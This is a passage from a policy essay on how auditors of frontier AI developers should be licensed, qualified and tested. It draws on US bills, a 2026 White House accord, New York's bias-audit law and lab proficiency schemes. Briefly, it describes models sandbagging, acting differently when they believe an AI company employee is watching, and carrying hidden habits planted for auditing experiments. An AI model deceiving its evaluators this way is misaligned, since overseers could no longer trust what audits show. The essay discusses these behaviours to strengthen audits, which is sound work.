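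The governor's office described the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to the reporter Richard Ramos. The laws contain rules of conduct for auditors, but the agency has not yet written the criteria for expertise and has until 2028 to do so.

### Requiring an audit before defining an auditor

An Illinois bill, SB 315, would instead require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, without first creating a way to approve that third party. On July 1, 2026, the California Assembly committee reported that the bill had passed and that Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he intended to sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

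The bill relies largely on disclosure instead of licensing. The lead auditor must sign a report that names the people involved, describes their methods and the information they reviewed, and explains any conflicts of interest. State officials can obtain the report and could challenge a weak one, but they would see these details only after the developer had chosen the auditor.

Whether this is enough depends on what the auditor has to determine. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. Someone skilled at examining records and internal controls could do much of that work. If a developer's framework commits it to a hacking test before every release, the auditor can check whether the test took place. Judging whether it was the right test requires technical expertise, and a developer free to choose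 its auditor may have little reason to pay for that.

Two California bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would avoid the gap. They would require yearly audits and have the Attorney General set professional standards for the auditors. Both were still before the legislature in July 2026.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, has even fewer requirements for auditors. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press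 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force added dates to the pledges. Each company is to hire its external auditor and form its internal team by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum internal standards for the companies' controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

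The timing creates a practical problem because the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards for the companies' controls are due, and a year before California has to publish its criteria for expertise. The two official descriptions of the job also differ. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, while in the December statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". A firm that is good at checking controls may not know how to find a dangerous ability in a model.

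Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of any definition of a qualified or independent auditor a critical gap. Two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review and agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably benefit from a rule that required accreditation, but the gap is plain from the accord's terms.

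There is still an argument for starting without a qualification rule, because waiting for a perfect license would leave models unexamined, and early audits would show regulators which skills matter. In 2024, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what standards AI systems should have to meet and that the way to learn was to try out a testing regime. Its 2026 proposal for legislation would likewise begin audits before a licensing system is in place. Developers would have to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, while the government would publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

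Temporary arrangements risk becoming permanent. California's agency must consider the existing practices of auditors and AI companies when it writes its criteria. If the auditors hired in December 2026 have set a low standard by then, the agency may treat it as normal. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting unlicensed auditors work only until a fixed date and by requiring all of them to apply for a license.

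### A single national license

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make audits compulsory and license the auditors, known as IVOs. CAISI, the federal center that helped test Kimi K3, would set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. It would also receive their findings, refer serious matters to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke the licenses of IVOs that broke the rules. Developers would have to give IVOs prompt access to unredacted records and to staff.

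The federal audit would also be harder to perform than the Illinois one, because an IVO would have to assess whether a developer's safety framework and risk-reduction efforts were adequate, as well as whether the developer had complied with the law. This makes the license more necessary, since an auditor without technical knowledge could not do the job, and more valuable, since developers would have to buy the service from a license holder.

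Another advantage of CAISI as a licensing body is that its staff would evaluate AI systems themselves as well as supervise the auditors, so they could notice when an auditor was using a test that was outdated for the latest models. California's Government Operations Agency would have to learn this from its working groups or the auditors' own reports. But a national license concentrates power. If CAISI approved weak auditors because it had lost its staff or come under political pressure, every developer in the country could use them.

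Trade associations have argued that separate state schemes would be worse. TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed SB 813 partly because Ohio (HB 628) and Connecticut (SB 5) were pursuing different versions of the same idea. It warned that developers might face several sets of technically incompatible "best practices" without any gain in safety. For instance, one state might expect auditors to keep detailed records of a dangerous test while another expected them to delete the results. Virginia legislators have also considered IVOs, in HB 797 and SB 384.

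SB 813 partly answers TechNet's objection by requiring California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to let companies reuse audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Several states working separately may also discover good methods sooner than one national office. But the objection is strongest for frontier models, which companies release nationally or worldwide. Their dangers are the same in every state, so there is little reason for auditors' qualifications to differ.

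Industry groups have also complained about the absence of standards. Opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations wrote that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who owed a duty of confidentiality and faced legal consequences for misconduct. The Chamber and TechNet later opposed SB 813, which was meant to meet some of those demands, although the Chamber said it would drop its opposition if legislators amended the bill. Their criticisms of the commission had merit, but a legislature that delays every audit requirement until a complete profession exists may wait a long time, since few people will train as AI auditors before anyone has to hire one.

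### Letting the industry run its own body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its member firms. It tests brokers before they may sell investments, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them. Most firms that deal in securities with the public have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most changes to its rules.

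FINRA mainly supervises brokerage firms, which correspond to AI developers rather than to their auditors. An AI version could therefore either examine developers with its own staff or approve outside auditors and require its member developers to use them. If it approved auditors, those developers would pay for both the licensing body and the audits.

The main attraction of private licensing is speed. AI companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and an industry-funded body could match their salaries more easily than a state agency could. Private bodies can also choose a faster schedule than most legislatures would. Desai describes a joint service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, an organization that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests that auditors repeat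 every quarter. The White House accord could lead to something broader, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Copying FINRA exactly would lose some of this speed. FINRA usually has to submit rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which invites public comment before it decides. An AI licensing body without such supervision could act faster, but the companies would be approving their own auditors with nobody to overrule them.

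The size of the industry matters even more. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. If six frontier developers funded an AI body equally, expelling one would cut its income by about 17%, and a threat by two of them to leave could be enough to stop a rule they disliked. The body would need compulsory membership and a levy that no company could withhold. Even then, the developers would share an interest in cheap audits, so a public agency should make the final decision on who qualifies as an auditor.

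### When government should do the audit

The small number of frontier developers also means that private auditors may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release and would build a market of private assessors from scratch. The institute observes that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

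A rough calculation with invented figures supports this. Suppose that five developers each release six models a year and that testing each one before release takes eight people four weeks. The 30 tests would take 960 person-weeks, or about 21 full-time staff at 46 working weeks a year. If all five developers released a model in the same month, the government would need 40 people at once, which is still a small agency. By contrast, the 5,000 routine systems in the earlier cost comparison would require about 435 staff even at only four person-weeks each, and private firms could do much of that work just as well.

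In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide which audits a public body should perform. They consider the danger of the technology, the sensitivity of the information auditors must see, and the cost of verifying a company's claims. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical audits of advanced models, particularly when auditors need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits, and tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

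For the duty to prevent cyberattacks, government testers would therefore examine a closed model with its safeguards switched off. This test reveals the model's full abilities and may involve classified knowledge about attacks. A private auditor could check whether the developer had trained its staff, kept its records and followed its own release procedure. Private auditors could also test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because anyone can download it. The danger may still justify a government test, preferably before the developer publishes the weights.

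The weak point of public auditing is capacity. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology discusses, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then delay companies slightly without protecting anyone. Stein and colleagues think that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. The figure of 21 in the example is far lower because it covers only tests before release. Legislators would have to fund those positions every year, even in years when nothing had gone wrong.

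The institute's framework also relies on liability for severe harm as a backstop and gives developers no blanket protection from it. Early versions of SB 813 offered developers that protection in return for a certificate, but they don't need this incentive if the law requires the audit.

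## Writing the expertise standard

Whoever licenses auditors needs a written account of what an auditor must be able to do. New York City began requiring audits without one. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year for differences in how it treats men and women and people of different races.

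### Audits without qualified auditors

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment. Auditors do not qualify if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The definition does not require training, experience or skill. Raji and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the city's text did not explain how to select or vet the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rules also left auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

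The bias audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 appears to require little expertise. Its main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the audited tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Federal employment agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and only requires employers to publish the result.

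Now suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating how much they could change the result. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5%, and their ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool selected all 20, the women's rate would be 65 ÷ 120 = 54.2%, higher than the men's. The published 0.9 is therefore much less certain than it looks. The city makes auditors report how many people they left out, but readers learn how the omission could affect the ratio only if the auditor thinks to explain it.

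Gerchick's team collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where the team could calculate a range, the true impact ratio might have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. That figure assumes that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, which the team accepts is unlikely. If those applicants resembled the others, the share falls to 28%.

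Some audits had more basic faults. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the divisor is the highest rate. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Other audits gave random scores to made-up applicants. This puts about half of any large group above the median, so the ratios are close to 1 whatever the tool does.

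*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why the quality varied so much. The researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Interviewees thought that backgrounds as different as social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology qualified them for the work. They also did four different jobs: preparing companies for an audit, carrying it out, advising on how to fix the problems, and certifying that somebody else had done the audit properly. One described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half female. Another said that the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results". The interviews do not cover the whole field,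 because some auditors declined to take part and the large consulting firms had not yet entered this market, but they do show people working without a settled idea of what the job involved or who was qualified to do it.

Better auditors alone would not have made New York's law effective. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for evidence of compliance by 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell whether the others were breaking it. Wright's team calls this situation null compliance. Even an excellent auditor cannot assess a tool that an employer never submits. New York also provides no comparison with licensed auditors doing the same work, so how much a license helps remains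 a guess.

The city's enforcement staff missed many of the faults. The New York State Comptroller reviewed their work in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the results. City staff had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. These concerned the quality of the audits and the auditors' independence, among other things, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits.) City staff had not consulted a city technology office that could have advised them.

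The department has promised to consult that office in future, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement from the department generally. Still, the city can only fine the employer for a faulty audit. The rule gives the city no grounds to exclude an auditor who lacks the necessary skill.

### Persons, teams or organizations

An expertise standard must first specify who has to meet it. A personal credential is easy to check, stays with its holder and gives the public someone to hold responsible. But no single person knows enough about biology, computer security and model training to audit a frontier developer alone.

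An organization can offer things that a person cannot, such as secure storage for confidential material and a second team to review the first team's conclusions. But an organization can also stay accredited after the people who qualified it have left. For example, a firm might qualify to audit biological risks because it employs two experienced virologists, then keep its certificate when both leave a month later.

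Approving the team for each audit would solve that problem, since the licensing body would know who was going to do the work. It would also delay every audit, when the developer may already be impatient to release its model. California's AB 1405 rightly requires the necessary skills of the team as a whole, but lets the auditor decide whether the team has them.

Brundage and colleagues would combine personal and organizational credentials. Individuals would earn certifications, and organizations could qualify for accreditation through their certified staff and their quality control systems. The licensing body could also require an organization to report the departure of any specialist on whom its accreditation depends, and to name in every audit report the people who did each part of the work. These two requirements would give the licensing body most of the benefit of approving each team,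 without the delay.

### General credentials and specialties

A single credential for all AI auditors would be easy for customers and courts to recognize, but it would have to cover so many subjects that an exam of reasonable length could not test any of them deeply. A person with only broad, shallow knowledge might pass and then lead an audit that requires deep expertise in one subject.

Brundage's team proposes a program with a foundation tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Endorsements above that tier cover specialties such as capability evaluation, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Two less familiar specialties are alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, and control, which concerns whether safeguards would hold if the model worked against them.

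Specialties also make the standard easier to update. After a jump in hacking ability like the one between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the licensing body could rewrite only the cybersecurity endorsement. But every endorsement needs its own experts to maintain it, and a licensing body with 20 endorsements could end up in the constant review that California's legislators feared for their planned commission.

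### Education, experience and demonstrated skill

Three people might apply for a cybersecurity endorsement. One wrote a doctoral thesis on encryption ten years ago. Another has spent eight years checking banks' security records. The third has no degree but discovered a serious flaw in widely used software last month and reported it to the manufacturer. A rule based on education would admit the first applicant, and one based on years of experience would admit the second. The third may know the most about how attackers use current models, but only a practical test is sure to give that applicant a chance.

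Degrees and years of service are popular requirements because officials can check them easily and applicants know in advance whether they qualify. Both become less informative when a field changes quickly. For example, nobody can have five years' experience with a type of model that is only a year old. A strict experience rule would also favor the developers' former employees.

Demonstrated skill is closer to the work an auditor will do than education or experience is. An applicant might submit working papers from an earlier audit, though confidentiality agreements will often prevent that, or take a proficiency test. But the test has to be kept secret, and the people who design it and judge the answers must be at least as skilled as the applicants. A sensible standard would use education and experience to decide who may take the test, with an exception for people who can show good work without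 either, and the test to decide who passes.

Credentials for different skills also need different expiry dates. The principles of sampling records or interviewing staff change slowly, so a credential in audit method might reasonably last five years. Knowledge of how to get the best performance from a model may be out of date within a year. But short terms are expensive. With 200 credential holders, cutting the term from five years to one raises the number of renewals from about 40 a year to 200. It therefore makes sense to reserve the shortest terms for the skills that go out of date fastest.

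### What existing standards require

Several organizations have already written requirements for people who examine AI, or plan to. They differ mainly in whom they cover and what proof they accept:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Proof of competence | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | An accreditor's review of staff and procedures | Ability to test a model |
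| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | Individual auditors | An earlier professional credential and an exam | Practical tests of dangerous abilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Teams that evaluate the most advanced models | Research, evaluation methods or work experience | Advance checks by an independent body |
| UK roadmap | A future profession | Undecided | The requirements themselves |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Individuals and organizations | Certifications by tier and specialty | Exam content and pass marks |

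The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The companion standard describes what an AI management system should contain. Such a system is the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organization controls its use or development of AI. Certifying bodies must use auditors who understand both AI and management systems. This would be a real improvement on New York's rule, because an outside accreditor checks the certifying body's competence. But the auditors assess the company's management system, and they do not have to be able to measure what a model can do.

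ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, offers individuals a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognized professional credential, such as ISACA's own for information systems auditors, and pass an exam on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Requiring an earlier credential ensures that candidates know how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, but it also excludes capable model testers who have never worked as auditors. An exam also cannot show whether someone who knows what a jailbreak is could find one.

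The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes much closer to describing the skills needed for frontier models. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, it calls for evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular danger. It suggests three kinds of evidence for this expertise. The first is a doctorate, recognized publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk. The second is having designed a published or widely used evaluation method. The third is three years of relevant applied work. If a field is too new for anyone to have three years in it, experience from a closely related field can count.

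This flexibility keeps the code from shutting out people in new fields, although the meaning of "equivalent" is open to dispute. More importantly, no independent body examines evaluators before they start. The developer decides whether an outside evaluator is adequately qualified, though the EU's AI Office may question that decision later. If an early search finds nobody suitable, the developer may proceed without an outside evaluator. A demanding definition of expertise can therefore reduce outside scrutiny if few people meet it.

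The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which includes auditing and related services. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, although independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market. The government, which left office in 2026, planned to bring together interested organizations to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for a future profession. That approach lets practitioners help define their own work, but it postpones the hard question of who should fail to qualify.

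The proposal from Brundage's team fits frontier audits best, but it lists the specialties without specifying what a candidate must do to earn each one. Several contributors also work for organizations that might seek accreditation, including METR and Apollo Research. Their experience is valuable, but they have an interest in a standard that rewards the methods they already use.

### Checking a procedure and testing a model

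The hacking test that a developer promises to run before every release best illustrates the gap between ISO/IEC 42006 and a frontier audit. A management-system auditor can confirm that a trained employee ran the test and a manager read the result, even if the test was far too weak to find the danger.

Kimi K3, for example, completed its simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester who ran the exercise once had a 90% chance of seeing it fail. Ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a tester would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. A management-system auditor might accept a signed record of a single failed attempt as proof that the developer had kept its promise, but a competent model evaluator would ask why the developer had stopped after one.

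A model may do much better with different instructions, additional software tools or more time, as well as with more attempts. It may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may have seen the test questions during training. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to watch for all of these and to check that the model they tested is the one the developer released.

A model's behavior may even depend on who is auditing it. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe is talking to them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had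 recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an evaluator has to design the test to detect the change in behavior. Experience in reviewing company policies would not teach someone how to design such a test.

A skilled model tester may not know how to choose a fair sample of records or recognize that a company has withheld something important. Management-system credentials are good evidence of those skills, and a licensing body could accept them for that part of the work.

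### A competence matrix for a frontier audit

A licensing body could put these ideas into a table that lists the tasks an audit team must be able to perform and the proof required for each. The following version is for an audit of a frontier developer's protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons:

| Area | What the team must be able to do | Evidence that would prove it | Insufficient alone |
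|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Bring out a model's full ability and estimate how reliably it succeeds | Finding an ability in a test model that a weaker evaluation missed | A general certificate in AI |
| Cybersecurity | Judge whether a model helps attackers, and whether outsiders could steal it | A timed exercise on an unfamiliar network, plus recently reported software flaws | Experience of reviewing security policies |
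| Biology | Judge whether a model's answers would give real help to someone planning an attack | Relevant laboratory work, plus grading of sample answers that agrees with other specialists | A biology degree |
| Training methods | Work out how data and later training changed a model | Experience of training models, plus finding a hidden change in a sample training record | Experience of using AI products |
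| Governance | Discover who can stop a release and whether they would | A mock investigation with conflicting documents and interviews | Knowledge of the relevant laws |
| Audit method | Decide how much evidence is enough and disclose what is missing | Working papers from which another auditor reaches the same conclusion | Years in the profession |

Suppose a firm scores 3 out of 3 in every area except training methods, where it scores 0. Its average of 2.5 looks excellent. But if it audited a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, nobody on the team could confirm the removal or judge how easily further training might restore the missing knowledge. The licensing body should therefore set a minimum score for each area and ignore the average.

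The required areas of expertise should match the scope of the audit. A team that examines only information security does not need a virologist if its license and report state this limit. Otherwise, a customer might see the word "accredited" and assume the auditor had checked everything.

The matrix also allows the standard to be specific without soon becoming outdated. The tasks in the second column are general enough to last for years, while the exercises that test them could change every few months without altering the standard, much as a driving examiner can choose a new route without rewriting the driving test. But someone has to replace the exercises. If the licensing body reuses an old network or model, applicants will learn the answers, and the matrix will look current when it is not.

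### Mirroring the developer or forming a consortium

Six areas may still be too few. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart on the audit team. For instance, an auditor who has never filtered training data may not know what to ask the engineers who decide which examples to remove. Chiodo also considers access to people more important than access to documents, so auditors must be able to talk knowledgeably with every kind of specialist they meet.

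Taken literally, the requirement would be extremely expensive. If a developer had, say, 60 distinct technical roles, every auditing firm would need 60 matching specialists, and a reorganization at the developer could disqualify every firm at once. Many roles also have little effect on the safety claims under audit. Chiodo bases this claim on professional experience, and Krywko does not report any comparison of mirrored teams with smaller ones.

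It works better for finding gaps. Before the audit, the lead auditor could list every role that affects the claims in question and name the audit team member who can examine it. If nobody on the team can examine a role, the auditor must either recruit someone who can or state in the report that the audit did not cover that work. This would keep the team's expertise connected to the developer's current practice, because a new role would show up as a blank on the list.

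Few organizations could fill such a list from their own staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect auditors to rely on subcontractors or form consortia, at least for the next few years. A large professional services firm might supply the audit method and project management while a specialized laboratory tests the model. One lead auditor would take responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the report.

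Consortia can miss risks that appear only when their members' findings are combined. Suppose a biology group finds a model dangerous without its safeguards but acceptable with them, while a security firm finds weaknesses in how the developer stores the model and rates them as moderate. Each report is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that a thief could obtain the dangerous version, because anyone who steals the model can remove its safeguards. The lead auditor therefore needs enough technical knowledge to understand every member's findings and notice such connections.

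A lead auditor might also lend its name and license to work it barely supervised. Brundage's team acknowledges this danger and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. A licensing body could go further and interview a lead auditor about how a past consortium reached its conclusion, which someone who had only signed the report would probably struggle to explain.

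### Who credentials might exclude

Every requirement in the matrix costs money to meet, which large firms can afford more easily. Suppose accreditation costs $60,000 a year. A firm that performs 100 audits a year would pay $600 per audit, while a research group that performs three would pay $20,000. Large accounting firms also employ many people who already hold the credentials that programs such as ISACA's require. Over time, the standard could come to describe what those firms do well, whether or not those skills help auditors find dangerous models.

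A credential that narrows the market to a few accounting firms would also make conflicts of interest harder to avoid. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), which considers audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, asks whether PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on a company such as Meta or Google if the same firm also audited its finances.

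New York's audit market complicates the objection because it became concentrated without any credential. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Without a credential, employers tend to rely on reputation and existing relationships, and a small firm has no official way to prove it is just as good. A credential based on demonstrated skill could help newcomers, but one based on years of service or earlier credentials would probably protect the established firms. The effect on competition therefore depends more on what evidence a credential requires than on whether there is one.

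Academics could lose more than small firms do. Many have the technical skills for an audit but no time to complete a professional qualification for work they might do twice a year. Brundage's team would offer them additional training and let people without accreditation perform limited tasks, such as technical analysis, under an accredited auditor. That would bring in useful expertise, but the accredited firm would decide whom to hire and might pass over a professor known for embarrassing AI companies.

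People affected by AI systems have a different kind of knowledge. Local Law 144 covers race and sex but not disability or age, so an auditor could calculate every required ratio correctly and still not find out that a tool rejected disabled applicants. Disabled job seekers might notice the problem first. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues did not think it was the auditor's job to meet the needs of job candidates as well as those of the company paying for the audit.

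It would make little sense to expect job seekers to pass an exam in audit method, and nobody needs a credential to contribute evidence. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) list civil society groups, regulators and law firms among those who already audit AI. The license requirement could therefore apply only to whoever signs a report that satisfies a statutory duty. Everyone else would still be free to test public systems and publish the results.

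New York's regulator has depended on outside researchers. Timko and Schmidt report that the 32 companies whose audits it reviewed came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. None of those researchers needed a license to find the audits. Under a certified regime, the law could let people like them submit evidence to the licensed auditor, who would have to respond to it in the published part of the report.

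## Testing whether auditors can find faults

A written examination is a poor test of whether an auditor can find faults, because each question already points to the problem. In an audit, the auditor has to suspect a fault without being prompted before looking for evidence of it.

Experiments with automated auditors suggest that this is the hard part. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) investigate models they had trained to have secret habits. One model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. The agent could read summaries of test conversations that directly described the rising enthusiasm, but it mistook the habit for a tendency to please the user. A multiple-choice question with "growing enthusiasm" among the answers would have been far easier.

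### Why past audits are weak evidence

A licensing body that instead judged applicants by their past audits would seldom know what those audits missed. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions that one large auditing firm conducted at almost 6,000 suppliers. Teams with less experience, or less of the firm's own training in audit skills, reported fewer violations. So did all-male teams, teams that included someone who had audited the same supplier before, and teams whose audit the supplier had paid for.

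These differences arose within a single firm, so accrediting an organization reveals little about the particular team it sends. But auditors don't necessarily report every violation that exists. Short and colleagues note that new inspectors may cite every trivial breach, while experienced ones may overlook minor breaches on purpose. A short report can mean that the factory is good, or that the auditor is poor or tolerant. Sometimes a disaster reveals faults that an audit did not report. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions only weeks earlier.

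The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, are similarly hard to interpret. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares four reports from late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. All four platforms must let users change how the platform recommends content. On YouTube, EY's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but on Facebook and Instagram they checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG reported that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems during the year.

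TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite comparable difficulties. The auditors also interpreted the law differently. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. For Meta's platforms, EY's auditors took this to refer to the user's stated age. For YouTube, they wrote that they had validated the sorting of minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but they published no figures.

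Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and TikTok may really have complied less well than the others. With one auditor per platform, nobody can separate differences between the platforms from differences between the auditors. Separating them would require several auditors to examine the same case. Some cases should also contain too little evidence to support any conclusion, so that auditors earn credit for saying so.

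### How other fields test laboratories

Medical, food and forensic laboratories routinely take proficiency tests, in which an organizer sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers with the known contents. For most of the tests that US rules cover, a clinical laboratory receives at least five samples three times a year and must get at least 80% right. It must handle them like patients' samples, with its usual staff and methods, and may not send them to another laboratory.

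Laboratories can also compare results when nobody knows the right answer. They all measure the same item, and the organizer looks for results that are far from the rest. An unusual result does not prove a mistake, since the majority may be wrong, but it is a reason to look for the cause.

### When government evaluators compared results

The American, British and Singaporean governments' AI institutes tried this second method in October and November 2024 by testing the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first measured 89.9% correct, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. If a law had set a limit of 90%, the model would have been below it in Singapore's test and above it in the other two.

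The teams shared their code and records to find out why. Their programs extracted the model's final answers differently and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. After they corrected this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. Government specialists made these mistakes on a public test they considered too easy for current models, so private auditors will probably make similar mistakes on harder tests.

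On a reading test, the results ranged from 73.3% in Britain to 82.7% in the United States, but here nobody had made an error. The American team had written more detailed instructions for the model and had it reason step by step. The same network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, writes in its guidance *Best Practice* (2026) that how strictly evaluators should standardize their prompts depends on what they want to learn. Anyone comparing auditors therefore has to tell them whether to measure a model's ordinary performance or its best, because otherwise the most skilled team may appear to have made a mistake.

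A larger exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, where the correct answer can be uncertain. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether the same behavior was harmful. The exercise also used two AI models as judges. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. An auditor who did not read the records of the test runs might have reported those failures as proof that the models were harmless.

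Taking part in such an exercise is weak evidence of competence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes leading each of the network's three published joint exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated and annotated material for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. A licensing body should therefore give applicants credit only for the parts of a joint test they performed.

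### Four teams and one hidden objective

None of these exercises could show whether an evaluator had missed a hidden danger, because nobody had planted one. In an auditing game, one group builds a model with a concealed fault, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is.

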